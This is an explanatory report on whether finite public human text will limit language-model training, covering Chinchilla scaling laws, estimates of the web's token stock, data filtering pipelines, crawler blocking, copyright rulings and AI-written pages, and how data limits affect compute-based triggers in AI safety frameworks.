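# Training data limits in AI capability forecasts and safety-framework triggers

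## Why the supply of training text matters to forecasts and safety rules

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their abilities from text that people wrote. Developers have improved them in large part by building bigger models and training them on more text. The public supply of this text is very large but finite, and training sets have grown far faster than people write. Developers will eventually reach a training data limit, where they have the money and chips for a larger training run but not enough new text for it. Forecasters care about this limit because a shortage of text could slow one of the main sources of progress in AI. The limit also matters to safety rules because several of them use the size of a training run as a rough sign of how capable and how dangerous the finished model may be.

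### What a model learns from

Before training starts, software cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024), a study from the research group Epoch AI, puts an English token at about 0.8 of a word, so a twelve-word sentence is about fifteen tokens. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Small models have millions of parameters, and the largest have more than a trillion.

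The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model would give the token that actually came next a higher probability another time. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The correct answer is always the next token in the text, so nobody has to label anything and developers can use raw text in such quantities.

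The standard measure of success at this stage is the loss, the average penalty for wrong guesses, so a lower loss is better. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. It is 0.69 if the model gave that token one chance in two, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred.

Later stages turn this text predictor into a useful assistant. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a graduate textbook, describes the usual sequence. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, then adjust it toward the answers that people prefer. For mathematics and programming, they add reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This stage needs problems and a way to check the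 answers, but the model writes the attempts itself. A shortage of human text therefore limits pretraining directly and reinforcement learning much less. This complicates any forecast based on text alone, especially since recent gains have increasingly come from the later stages, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news account of that year's International AI Safety Report.

### How computing power and text go together

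Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run performs. A simple formula gives it closely enough for most purposes:

C = 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). To process one token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. D counts a token each time the model processes it, so a run that goes through the same text four times has a D four times the size of its text. This repetition doesn't affect the formula, but it has to be accounted for when comparing D with the amount of text that exists.

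With a fixed compute budget C, a developer can train a larger model only by using fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in the budget should go into model size. Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They had trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of a single learning-rate schedule for every run, which made training on less data look less effective than it is.

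DeepMind also tested its answer at full scale. Its model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

Whether text can run short depends on which of the two rules applies. A computing budget a thousand times larger requires six or seven times as much text under the older rule and about thirty-two times as much under the newer one.

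### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their runs in a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because the next word in a text is never wholly predictable. The second term is the loss added by using too small a model, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the loss added by training on too little text, and it shrinks as D grows. The exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink. The published fit has E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

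The best use of a budget follows from the law with a little calculus. With C fixed, reading more tokens means having fewer parameters, so the third term falls while the second rises. The loss is lowest where a small percentage change in D gains exactly as much as the matching change in N loses:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

If the two exponents are equal, this rearranges to D/N = (B/A)^(1/α). The compute budget does not appear in this equation, so the best number of tokens per parameter is the same for small and large training runs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives this and notes that, with exponents of about 0.35, the ratio is 20 when B is about 2.85 times A. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and that ratio has become the standard rule of thumb for compute-optimal training, which splits a compute budget between model size and data to get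 the lowest loss.

From there it is a short step to the amount of text a budget calls for. If D = 20N, then N = D/20, and C = 6 × (D/20) × D. Solving for D gives:

D = √(20C/6)

Data needs grow with the square root of compute. A hundred times the compute calls for ten times the text.

A training run of 5×10^25 FLOP would need about 13 trillion tokens, the square root of 20 × (5×10^25) / 6, and the matching model would have about 645 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues' own projections fall on either side of this estimate, with 11 trillion tokens for a model of 520 billion parameters at 3.4×10^25 FLOP and 21 trillion tokens for a model of one trillion parameters at 1.3×10^26 FLOP.

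The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is rougher than this arithmetic suggests. The law's published exponents are close but not equal, and solving it with the published constants gives about 34 trillion tokens for the same run, with a model of only 240 billion parameters. For the 13-trillion-token case, the law gives a loss of 1.82, of which 1.69 is the floor, 0.04 comes from limited model size and 0.09 from limited data, so on those constants the run still has too little text. van Duijn and colleagues treat 20 as a calibration against real training runs, which seems right, and two of the three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues tried support that figure. The quality of the text also matters. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, cites later work in which better data lowered the best ratio.

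Developers also deliberately depart from the rule, because it minimizes loss for a given training budget without counting the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, a practice called overtraining. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. The square-root formula gives about 1.5 trillion tokens for the same compute, so Meta used roughly ten times as much text. Where overtraining is common, the formula underestimates demand for text.

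### Where a finite stock comes in

The formula can be rearranged to give the largest training run that a given stock of text can support: C = 0.3 × D². A stock of 400 trillion tokens supports a run of about 5×10^28 FLOP, a thousand times the compute of the run calculated above. Villalobos and colleagues arrive at the same two figures and expect training sets to reach the size of the usable stock between 2026 and 2032.

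A developer can still use more compute after that, but D no longer grows, so the third term of the law stays fixed and a bigger model can shrink only the second. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that returns diminish when either model size or data is held fixed while the other grows. A finite stock of text could therefore limit scaling by making each further multiplication of compute yield a smaller improvement than before.

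This outcome is possible but not certain, because the law describes only one way of training. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that it assumes every token is new to the model, but developers already reuse good text. Developers also train on text written by models and look for methods that learn more from each token. Even so, Lovelace and colleagues see compute growing faster than the supply of high-quality data, and they regard data as the bottleneck already.

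The extrapolation also extends far beyond the data. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, both at about 6×10^23 FLOP. A run that used the whole stock of training text would take nearly 100,000 times as much compute. A straight line on a logarithmic chart may well hold that far, but a bend would not be surprising.

### Safety frameworks and their triggers

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that twelve companies had published one by December 2025. Most rely on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company needs stronger safeguards. For example, one threshold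 in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The company plans to respond with measures including filters on what the model will answer and tighter security.

To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, the company runs evaluations, which include sets of test questions, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, and trials in which novices work with the model's help. Thorough evaluations take time and scarce experts, so developers and regulators need a way to decide when they are due. A trigger is a measurable condition that obliges a developer or a regulator to act, for instance to evaluate a model before release. Laws often use training compute as a trigger because a developer can calculate it from N and D before the run begins. Company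 practice is mixed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, depends on compute thresholds in the law, while its Preparedness Framework does not.

Compute is only a proxy for capability, and how much capability a given amount of compute yields depends partly on how much training text is available. If text runs short, the same number of operations may produce a less capable model than it did when lawmakers set the compute threshold. Better training methods produce a more capable model from the same compute, so some analysts prefer to use effective compute, which multiplies the raw operations by the gain from those methods.

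An estimate of the text supply is most commonly used in a forecast. An analyst projects how fast training runs will grow, converts that growth into tokens, and compares the result with the stock of text to find the year after which further progress has to come from something other than more human text. The estimate could also form part of a trigger in a safety rule. The rule might call for fresh evaluations when a training set passes a certain size, or when a developer finds a way around the shortage. This use is rarer. METR found nine elements common to the companies' policies, ranging from capability thresholds to the security of model files, and none concerns training data.

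### From a count of text to a date, and on to a rule

The calculation follows a fixed order because each step uses the number from the one before. It starts with the raw stock, which is all the public human-written text that anyone could in principle collect. Filtering removes text that is not worth training on. Repetition then adds to the total, since a model still learns something from good text the second or third time. The result is the effective stock. Growth in training sets then gives the exhaustion date, the year in which a single training run would use the entire effective stock. A single set of round numbers serves as the running example.

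| Step | Running example |
|---|---|
| Raw stock | 510 trillion tokens |
| After filtering | 20% kept, about 100 trillion |
| After crediting repetition | four passes, worth about 380 trillion new tokens |
| Demand | 15 trillion tokens in 2024, growing 2.4-fold a year |
| Exhaustion date | around the start of 2028 |

The raw stock and the growth rate are Villalobos and colleagues' central estimates. The stock estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion tokens. Errors in it shift the date relatively little, because training sets that grow 2.4-fold a year double in less than ten months. A stock twice as large would therefore delay the date by less than a year.

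Synthetic data, which models produce or rewrite, can add to the supply, but analysts need to count it separately because its value varies so much with how developers make it. Gains in data efficiency reduce the amount of text needed to reach a given level of performance. After accounting for both, an analyst can put a fixed stock of text into the scaling law, estimate how much the limit reduces performance, and ask how far capability still depends on public text. The analyst needs those results to judge how a data limit affects a trigger based on compute, and whether a trigger should measure data instead.

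## Estimating how much public human text exists

Nobody has a list of every page on the web, so estimates of the raw stock come from multiplying averages. The running example's 510 trillion tokens are the work of Villalobos and colleagues. They took the number of pages in Google's index, multiplied it by the amount of text on an average page, and converted the product into tokens:

tokens = pages × bytes of text per page ÷ bytes per token

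The central values are 250 billion pages, 7,000 bytes per page (a byte stores one letter of English) and 4 bytes per token, so an average page holds about 1,750 tokens and the whole index about 440 trillion. The published figure is somewhat higher because it is the median of many calculations, each using inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges, and some of those ranges extend much further in the direction that raises the total than in the direction that lowers it.

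### Counting pages and the text on them

The page count is by far the most uncertain input, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. To estimate it, Villalobos and colleagues chose 100 words, from very common to rare, and measured how often each appears in RefinedWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages. Then they looked up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word appears on one page in a hundred and Google reports 2.5 billion results, Google's index should hold about 250 billion pages. The estimates from the 100 words varied by more than a factor of ten, with a median of 250 billion.

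Google's result counts are doubtful too. The team collected them through Google's API, but the ordinary search page reports about half as many results for the same words. An index half the size would reduce the estimated stock to roughly 250 trillion tokens, and there is no way to choose between the two counts using this method.

The estimate of text per page is much more certain. It comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that has copied the public web since 2008. Its average page held 6,100 bytes of plain text in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021, excluding the computer code that makes the full page 10 to 20 times larger. Common Crawl has about 75 billion unique addresses. At 1,750 tokens each, they hold about 130 trillion tokens, the total that Villalobos and colleagues report for the archive.

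The estimate assumes that the stock of text grows by 0 to 10% a year, a range based on conflicting evidence. The number of internet users rises by a few percent a year, yet Google's index has fluctuated around the same size for a decade. Dead links may offset new pages, since 2% to 16% of links break each year, or Google may cap its index. The uncertainty hardly matters, because even at 10% a year the stock grows by only 46% in four years, and training sets that grow 2.4-fold a year would use up that extra text in about five months.

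### A ceiling from the number of internet users

As a check, the team also estimated the stock from the number of people writing online. They used user statistics from large platforms to estimate that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They scaled that amount down for earlier years in proportion to the number of internet users, which they modelled as world population times the share of people online. The yearly amounts add up to 3,100 trillion tokens, about ten years of writing at the 2024 rate.

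This check gives only an upper bound on the size of the indexed web, because it assumes that the average user writes as much as ever and that nobody deletes anything, and it includes text behind logins that search engines can't reach. It would have shown that an estimate of 5,000 trillion tokens was too high, but it can't show whether 510 trillion or 200 trillion is closer to the true figure.

| Stock | Trillions of tokens | 95% interval |
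|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including text behind logins | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Closed platforms | about 760 | none; order of magnitude only |
| Instant messages | over 1,000 | none |
| Images, as equivalent text | 300 | none |
| Video, as equivalent text | 1,350 | none |

### Private text, pictures and video

The figure for closed platforms is even rougher. Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text a few social networks hold and divided each estimate by that network's share of web traffic. Facebook has about 100 trillion tokens and 3.6% of traffic, which gives a total of about 3,000 trillion. The same calculation gives only 140 trillion for Reddit, the only one of these networks with accurate public statistics. The 760 trillion in the table is the geometric mean of four such estimates.

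Villalobos and colleagues based their estimate for messages on the 100 billion a day that Meta's apps carried in 2020. To convert the average message of 5.66 words into tokens, they multiplied by 0.8 words per token when they should have divided. This gave 4.5 tokens per message instead of about 7, and a yearly flow of 165 trillion tokens instead of about 260 trillion. The error doesn't change the conclusion, because the obstacles to using messages are privacy and access. People sent them without expecting anyone to train on them, and the researchers call such use "a grave violation" of privacy that would probably end up in court. The text is also split among rival companies, so no single training run could use all of it. Even without these obstacles, platforms and messages together would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half.

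Comparing images and video with text requires converting them to tokens, and the conversion rate is mostly a convention. The team valued an image at 30 tokens, a middle point between one estimate of three and the hundreds that image software typically uses. They counted each second of video as one image, or 30 tokens. That is generous if most of what a model can learn from a video is in the speech, because people speak at most four or five tokens a second.

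### Why the 2022 estimate gave a much earlier date

In November 2022, the same group (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues) projected in *Will we run out of ML data?* that high-quality text would be used up in 2024, with 90% intervals that ended before 2026. They projected that low-quality text would last until about 2032 if training sets kept growing as they had, or 2040 if available computing power limited that growth.

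They defined high-quality text as the kind that developers commonly used to train large language models. At the time, developers relied on curated sources such as books and Wikipedia. A stock defined this way is bound to look nearly exhausted because it consists of what developers are already using.

Models trained on RefinedWeb, a set of 5 trillion tokens filtered from Common Crawl, then outperformed models trained on curated collections. The 2024 paper therefore dropped the division into high and low quality. It counted any web text that survives filtering, which it estimated at 10 to 40% of the total, and adjusted its estimate upward to account for training on that text more than once.

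The running example shows how much this mattered. A stock of 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's training set, runs out in 2024 by definition. Including filtered web text raises the stock to 100 trillion and moves the date back by a little over two years. Counting four passes over the text raises it to 380 trillion and adds another year and a half. The 2024 paper did include new measurements, and it covered all languages, while the earlier one had counted only English. Covering all languages roughly doubles the stock, which adds less than ten months. But most of the text behind the later date was already in the 2022 team's figures, classed as low-quality and treated as second best. The team had counted enough of this low-quality text to last into the 2030s.

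### Sites that refuse crawlers

The estimate of 510 trillion tokens covers existing text, whether or not developers have permission to collect it. Website owners use a file called robots.txt to list which crawlers (programs that copy web pages) may visit. The file has no legal force, but the major search engines follow it.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, tracked the robots.txt files of 14,000 sites month by month from 2016 to April 2024. Text from these sites is used in three open training collections. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) report that the share of tokens on sites that fully block at least one AI organisation's crawler rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% a year later. Among the largest and best-maintained sites, it rose from under 3% to 20–33%. Terms of service restrict far more, about 45% of the tokens in one collection,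 but most crawlers ignore those terms.

These figures overstate the loss to any one developer, because a site is counted even if it blocks only one company. The leading sites in one collection blocked OpenAI's crawlers from 26% of their tokens, Anthropic's from 13% and Meta's from 4%, so the usable stock of text differs by company.

Later counts of sites that block AI crawlers vary widely depending on which sites they cover. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6% of the million most popular sites fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler in August and September 2025, and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's. Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*, reported that 79% of nearly a hundred leading British and American news sites block at least one training crawler. In the same survey, according to Search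 Engine Journal, 75% blocked Common Crawl. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) found that 82% of 569 startup sites named no AI crawler in their robots.txt files in October 2026.

Blocking removes a modest share of the text but a large share of the journalism. It also favours less reliable sources. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) recorded 27 reputable news sites that switched from explicitly allowing an AI crawler to blocking it between September 2023 and May 2025, and one misinformation site that did the same. This difference barely affects token counts. Blocking also doesn't remove pages that Common Crawl copied years ago, so the text lost is mainly new writing.

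### Courts, licences and scanned books

*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reported in November that it is still an open question in the United States whether developers may train on copyrighted text without permission. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had lawfully trained on copyrighted books but had wrongly taken millions of them from pirate websites. In July 2026 another judge approved the resulting settlement of $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book for some 482,000 books, according to AP (2026).

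In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, a defunct startup that had built a legal search tool from material derived from Thomson Reuters' case summaries. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes it as the first American appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges stressed this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect other courts to test the reasoning in such cases soon. A broad ruling against developers would shrink the usable stock of text faster than robots.txt restrictions could.

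Developers can also buy licences to use blocked text, and Judge Alsup accepted that Anthropic could buy print books and scan them for training. The estimate of 510 trillion tokens covers only the web, so scanned books add to it, but not by much. In a sample that Villalobos and colleagues used to compare tokenizers, the average book had about 140,000 tokens, so ten million books would hold 1.4 trillion, less than a tenth of Llama 3's training set.

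Price is a bigger obstacle. The 482,000 books in the settlement hold about 67 billion tokens, so the settlement works out to 2.2 cents a token. At that rate, 100 trillion tokens would cost $2.2 trillion. A piracy settlement isn't a market price, and ordinary web text should be far cheaper than books, but nobody will license the web at anything like book rates. Commissioning new text also looks expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

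### Pages written by AI

The raw stock includes only human writing by definition, so measuring it now requires separating human text from AI text. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and ran them through Open Pangram, a freely available detector. The detector flagged 10% of the sampled pages from the July 2026 snapshot as written or substantially edited by AI.

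Among pages dated after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the AI share was 35%. This figure is closer to the AI share of new writing, which is what forecasters want to know. But only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew Research Center warns that they aren't a random subset of the web.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also starts from Common Crawl and Open Pangram but gets a far higher number. It estimates that 24% of all pages in August 2026 contained AI-written or AI-edited text. Among English-only pages, the figure is 33%, more than three times Pew's.

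One difference is that they corrected for the detector's mistakes. They measured how often it flagged human text using pages from before 2022, when almost nobody was publishing AI text, and how often it missed AI text using texts of known origin. Open Pangram caught about 72% of fully AI-generated English text and 36% of AI text in other languages.

But that correction can't explain the gap, because even if Pew's detector also missed 28% of AI pages, Pew's 10% would rise only to about 14%. More of the gap probably comes from which pages each team scanned and where it set the cut-off. Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. Their cut-off flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, compared with about 1% in Pew's samples, so it probably also caught pages lightly edited with AI that Pew's did not. For English, a tenth and a third are both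 defensible estimates, depending on how much AI editing makes a person's page count as an AI page.

New AI-written pages don't reduce the stock of human text, but they inflate later estimates of it. Based on Visokay and colleagues' trend, about 11% of pages contained AI text in January 2025, so the 2024 estimate was slightly too high at most. Repeating the Google count today could overstate the human stock by up to a third. The excess would come mostly from less-linked sites. AI text appears on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites, 11.6% from the most-linked, and about 6% from American government and university sites.

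### Smaller stocks in other languages

The total is also unevenly divided among languages. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English. The Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet estimates that only 20% of web content is in English, and if that is right, Common Crawl and perhaps Google are missing much of the web in other languages. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the total stock would then be up to 2.25 times larger, though none of the extra text would be in English.

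Chinese is the extreme case among major languages, with 1.3% of web content, according to W3Techs figures cited in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). If that share held for tokens, the indexed web would contain about 6.6 trillion tokens of Chinese. Filtering would leave 1.3 trillion, and training on those four times would be equivalent to having about 5 trillion, a third of what Meta used for one model in 2024. Much Chinese writing is in apps such as WeChat and Douyin, which don't share data with outside developers.

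In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028, in fields including manufacturing, energy, healthcare and finance. These datasets may be valuable, but they are specialised records and can't replace trillions of tokens of everyday prose. Chinese developers also train on English, so the shortage of Chinese text affects how well a model handles Chinese more than whether developers can train one at all.

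### How each error would show

Training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, so an estimate of the text stock that is off by a factor of k moves the projected exhaustion date by ln k / ln 2.4 years. The table applies this rule to the raw stock, assuming that filtering and repetition scale every estimate by the same factor.

| Error | How it would show | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Google's index is really 100 billion or 1,200 billion pages | New crawls stop finding unseen pages much sooner, or much later, than expected | One year earlier to almost two years later |
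| Pages hold more or less text than assumed | Common Crawl's yearly averages drift outside 6,100 to 8,200 bytes | About two months either way |
| The count misses non-English pages | Surveys of web languages keep disagreeing with Common Crawl | Up to 11 months later |
| Blocking removes a tenth to a third of the text | Fresh crawls yield less news than old ones from the same sites | One to six months earlier |
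| A new count includes AI-written pages | The stock grows faster than the number of users, mostly on little-linked commercial sites | About four months earlier once corrected |
| The definition of usable text is too narrow | Developers train good models on more text than supposedly exists | Several years later |

The last of these would be easy to spot if developers published the size of their training sets, but many don't. Villalobos and colleagues had to leave GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of their data for that reason.

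## Deciding how much text survives filtering

The raw stock of 510 trillion tokens includes cookie notices, keyword lists written for search engines, and many copies of the same licence text. Developers discard most of the stock before training. The running example assumes that they keep 20%, which is near the middle of the 10 to 40% range that Villalobos and colleagues chose. The top of that range leaves four times as much text as the bottom.

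### How a crawl becomes a training set

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes the pipeline that produced RefinedWeb, which is typical. It started with the HTML of the pages in Common Crawl and skipped pages from a blocklist of 4.6 million adult and fraudulent sites. It then extracted the main text of each remaining page, leaving out menus, headers and adverts, and kept only pages in English. These steps left 48% of the documents.

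Rule-based filters, which take little compute and don't require understanding the text, then rejected pages that repeated the same lines too often, had too many symbols per word, or were far too short or too long. Only 23% of the documents passed.

Deduplication used exact matching to cut any passage of more than 50 tokens that also appeared elsewhere. To catch near copies, it converted the five-word sequences in each page into a short numerical fingerprint and kept only one page when two fingerprints were close enough. Just over a tenth of the original documents remained. A one-billion-parameter model averaged 52.7% on six tasks when trained on the extracted text, 54.3% after rule-based filtering and 56.2% after deduplication.

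The RefinedWeb team stopped there because they feared that a learned filter would add its own biases. Most later pipelines include one, usually a classifier, which is a small model that scores every page for how useful it is likely to be in training. Developers train the classifier on examples of text they want more of, mixed with ordinary pages, and then keep the pages that score above a cut-off.

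### Where the 10 to 40% comes from

Villalobos and colleagues based their range on two studies and appear to have misread both. They say RefinedWeb's filtering removed around 30% of the text, but the RefinedWeb paper gives 50.8%.

*When Less is More* (Marion, Wang and colleagues, 2023) ranked web text by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a passage is to an existing language model, and trained small models on different slices of the ranking. The middle half, which leaves out the most and least predictable text, worked best. Training on it improved the trained model's perplexity on test text by about 1% compared with training on everything. The middle 30% did almost as well.

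Villalobos and colleagues took the low end of their range, 10%, from this result. They reasoned that ordinary filters had cut the crawl to 20% of its size and that pruning then removed half of the remainder. But the 20% was a random sample that Marion and colleagues drew to save computing power, so it does not measure how much text filters reject. Together, the two studies suggest that rules keep about half of the text and pruning keeps half of that, or about 25% in all. This is close to the 20% in the running example, so the mistake has little effect on the central figure, but it leaves the 10% end without its original support.

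### Stricter filters since 2024

Later work better supports a low figure. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, processed 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, each a separate crawl of the web. Text extraction and basic filtering left 36 trillion tokens, deduplication within each snapshot reduced that to 20 trillion, and further filtering reduced it to 15 trillion.

The FineWeb team also tried deduplicating across all the snapshots at once. This left only 4 trillion tokens and barely improved the model. In one old snapshot, the tenth of the text that the software kept was worse than what it removed. Good pages probably stay online longer, so the software had already kept their copies from later snapshots, and the text left in the old one contained a lot of adverts and bad formatting.

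Penedo and colleagues also made a stricter version of FineWeb, called FineWeb-Edu. They had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5, trained a classifier to imitate the ratings, and kept pages that scored at least 3, about 8% of FineWeb. In a test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the stricter set raised the score on MMLU from 33% to 37% and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. The amount of text kept depends heavily on the cut-off. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a paper on a later dataset built from FineWeb, a minimum score of 3 leaves 1.3 trillion tokens and a minimum of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion.

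*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) sets up a contest in which everyone uses the same training code, so that only the data differs. The pool holds 240 trillion tokens, including repeat visits to the same pages. The team's own entry kept 1.4% of the documents, or 3.8 trillion tokens. To filter them, the team trained a classifier using answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply as examples of good text. Keeping the top 10% of pages by classifier score gave an average of 41.0 across 22 tasks, against 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. A larger run on the same data reached 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much compute.

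*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) objected that filters this strict leave too little text for long training runs. The team ran the classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM on the same snapshot. Only 10% of the pages rated highly by at least one classifier were rated highly by both. So the team scored each page with three classifiers and kept the highest score. This raised the share of text rated high-quality to 25%, from between 8% and 14% with any single classifier, and the resulting model was slightly better on average. The team also found that the usual hand-written rules were removing 18% of the high-quality text, and stopped applying them to pages that the classifiers rated highly.

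The finished dataset has 4.4 trillion unique tokens of real text and 1.9 trillion tokens of synthetic text. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from this dataset, scored 70.3% on MMLU. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same number of tokens, scored 65.3%, though the average gap over ten tests was only half a point.

Pipelines from 2025 and 2026 mostly reuse these parts. *GneissWeb* starts from FineWeb. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on an open model of that name, lists FineWeb-Edu among its sources. *InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance study, scores pages by averaging the outputs of two existing classifiers. The leading companies treat their filtering methods as trade secrets, so outsiders don't know what share of the web they keep.

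The open datasets allow a rough check on the 20%. English makes up 45% of Common Crawl's pages, or roughly 59 trillion of its 130 trillion tokens. From this, the RefinedWeb team kept 5 trillion tokens, Su and colleagues 4.4 trillion, and Liu and colleagues 3.7 trillion after removing duplicates. That is 6 to 9%, and none of the three had used a classifier to discard text at that point. The share is probably this low mainly because the raw count includes menus and copies of the same text at different addresses. Google's index may contain fewer copies than Common Crawl, and other languages may differ, but on this evidence 10% is a much safer guess than 40%.

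### Why the best filter depends on the size of the run

A strict filter raises average token quality but leaves fewer tokens, so a long training run has to repeat the text more often, and each extra pass helps less than the one before. The table shows how many passes a run of 15 trillion tokens would need over each dataset, with near-duplicates removed and only real text counted.

| Dataset | Unique tokens | Passes in a 15-trillion-token run |
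|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 5 trillion | 3 |
| Nemotron-CC | 4.4 trillion | 3 to 4 |
| DataComp-LM | 1 trillion | 15 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.2 trillion | 75 |

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the trade-off most clearly, using models that match images to captions. It compared training on all of a set of 128 million image-caption pairs with training on only the best 10%. When the model saw 128 million examples in total, the filtered set had a 7.5% advantage in average accuracy. By 450 million examples, the model had seen each filtered pair more than 30 times, and from then on the unfiltered set was better. When theותpaper varied how much data to keep, the strictest filters did best in the shortest runs but not in the longest.

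Image models learn by comparing pairs with one another and usually make many more passes than language models, so the crossing point of 30-odd passes doesn't carry over to text. The reason for the reversal does. InfoLaw expresses it in a formula for text, which treats training as the gathering of information:

information = Σ f × M × log K × (1 − e^(−λR / log K))

The sum runs over six grades of text, ranked by classifier score. M is the number of unique tokens from a grade, R is the number of passes over them, K is the total number of tokens read, and f is the worth of a token in that grade. The part in brackets rises towards 1 as R grows, which limits how much each grade can contribute. The rate λ is higher for larger models, so they exhaust a text in fewer passes. Liu and colleagues fitted the formula to 27 training runs and found that f falls by 60% with each step down in grade. A fresh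 token from the second grade is therefore worth less than half as much as a fresh one from the top grade, but more than a top-grade token the model has already read many times.

The team then used the formula to find the best mix for a 7-billion-parameter model with 500 billion tokens to choose from. For a run of 300 billion tokens, nearly everything should come from the top 20% of pages. For a run of a trillion, the model should draw on the top 40%, but still train on the top 5% about 16 times. These mixes are predictions, and the team tested a recommended mix only on a 2.5-billion-parameter model, where it beat the alternatives.

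DataComp-LM's results seem to contradict this. Li and colleagues found that datasets kept nearly the same ranking as models grew from 400 million to 7 billion parameters, which would mean that developers can choose a filter by testing it on small models. But their contest gives each run a pool about 57 times the size of its training set. A filter can discard 98% of such a pool and still leave enough for a single pass, so strict filtering has little downside in the contest. In the running example, the raw stock at the exhaustion date is only about 1.3 times the size of the training set. InfoLaw's experiments are much closer to that situation, and at that ratio its formula also gives the best results when about the top 20% is kept. The agreement with the running example is partly luck, since this is 20% of text that has already been through extraction, rules and deduplication. However, a frontier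 model has far more than 7 billion parameters and would benefit from more variety.

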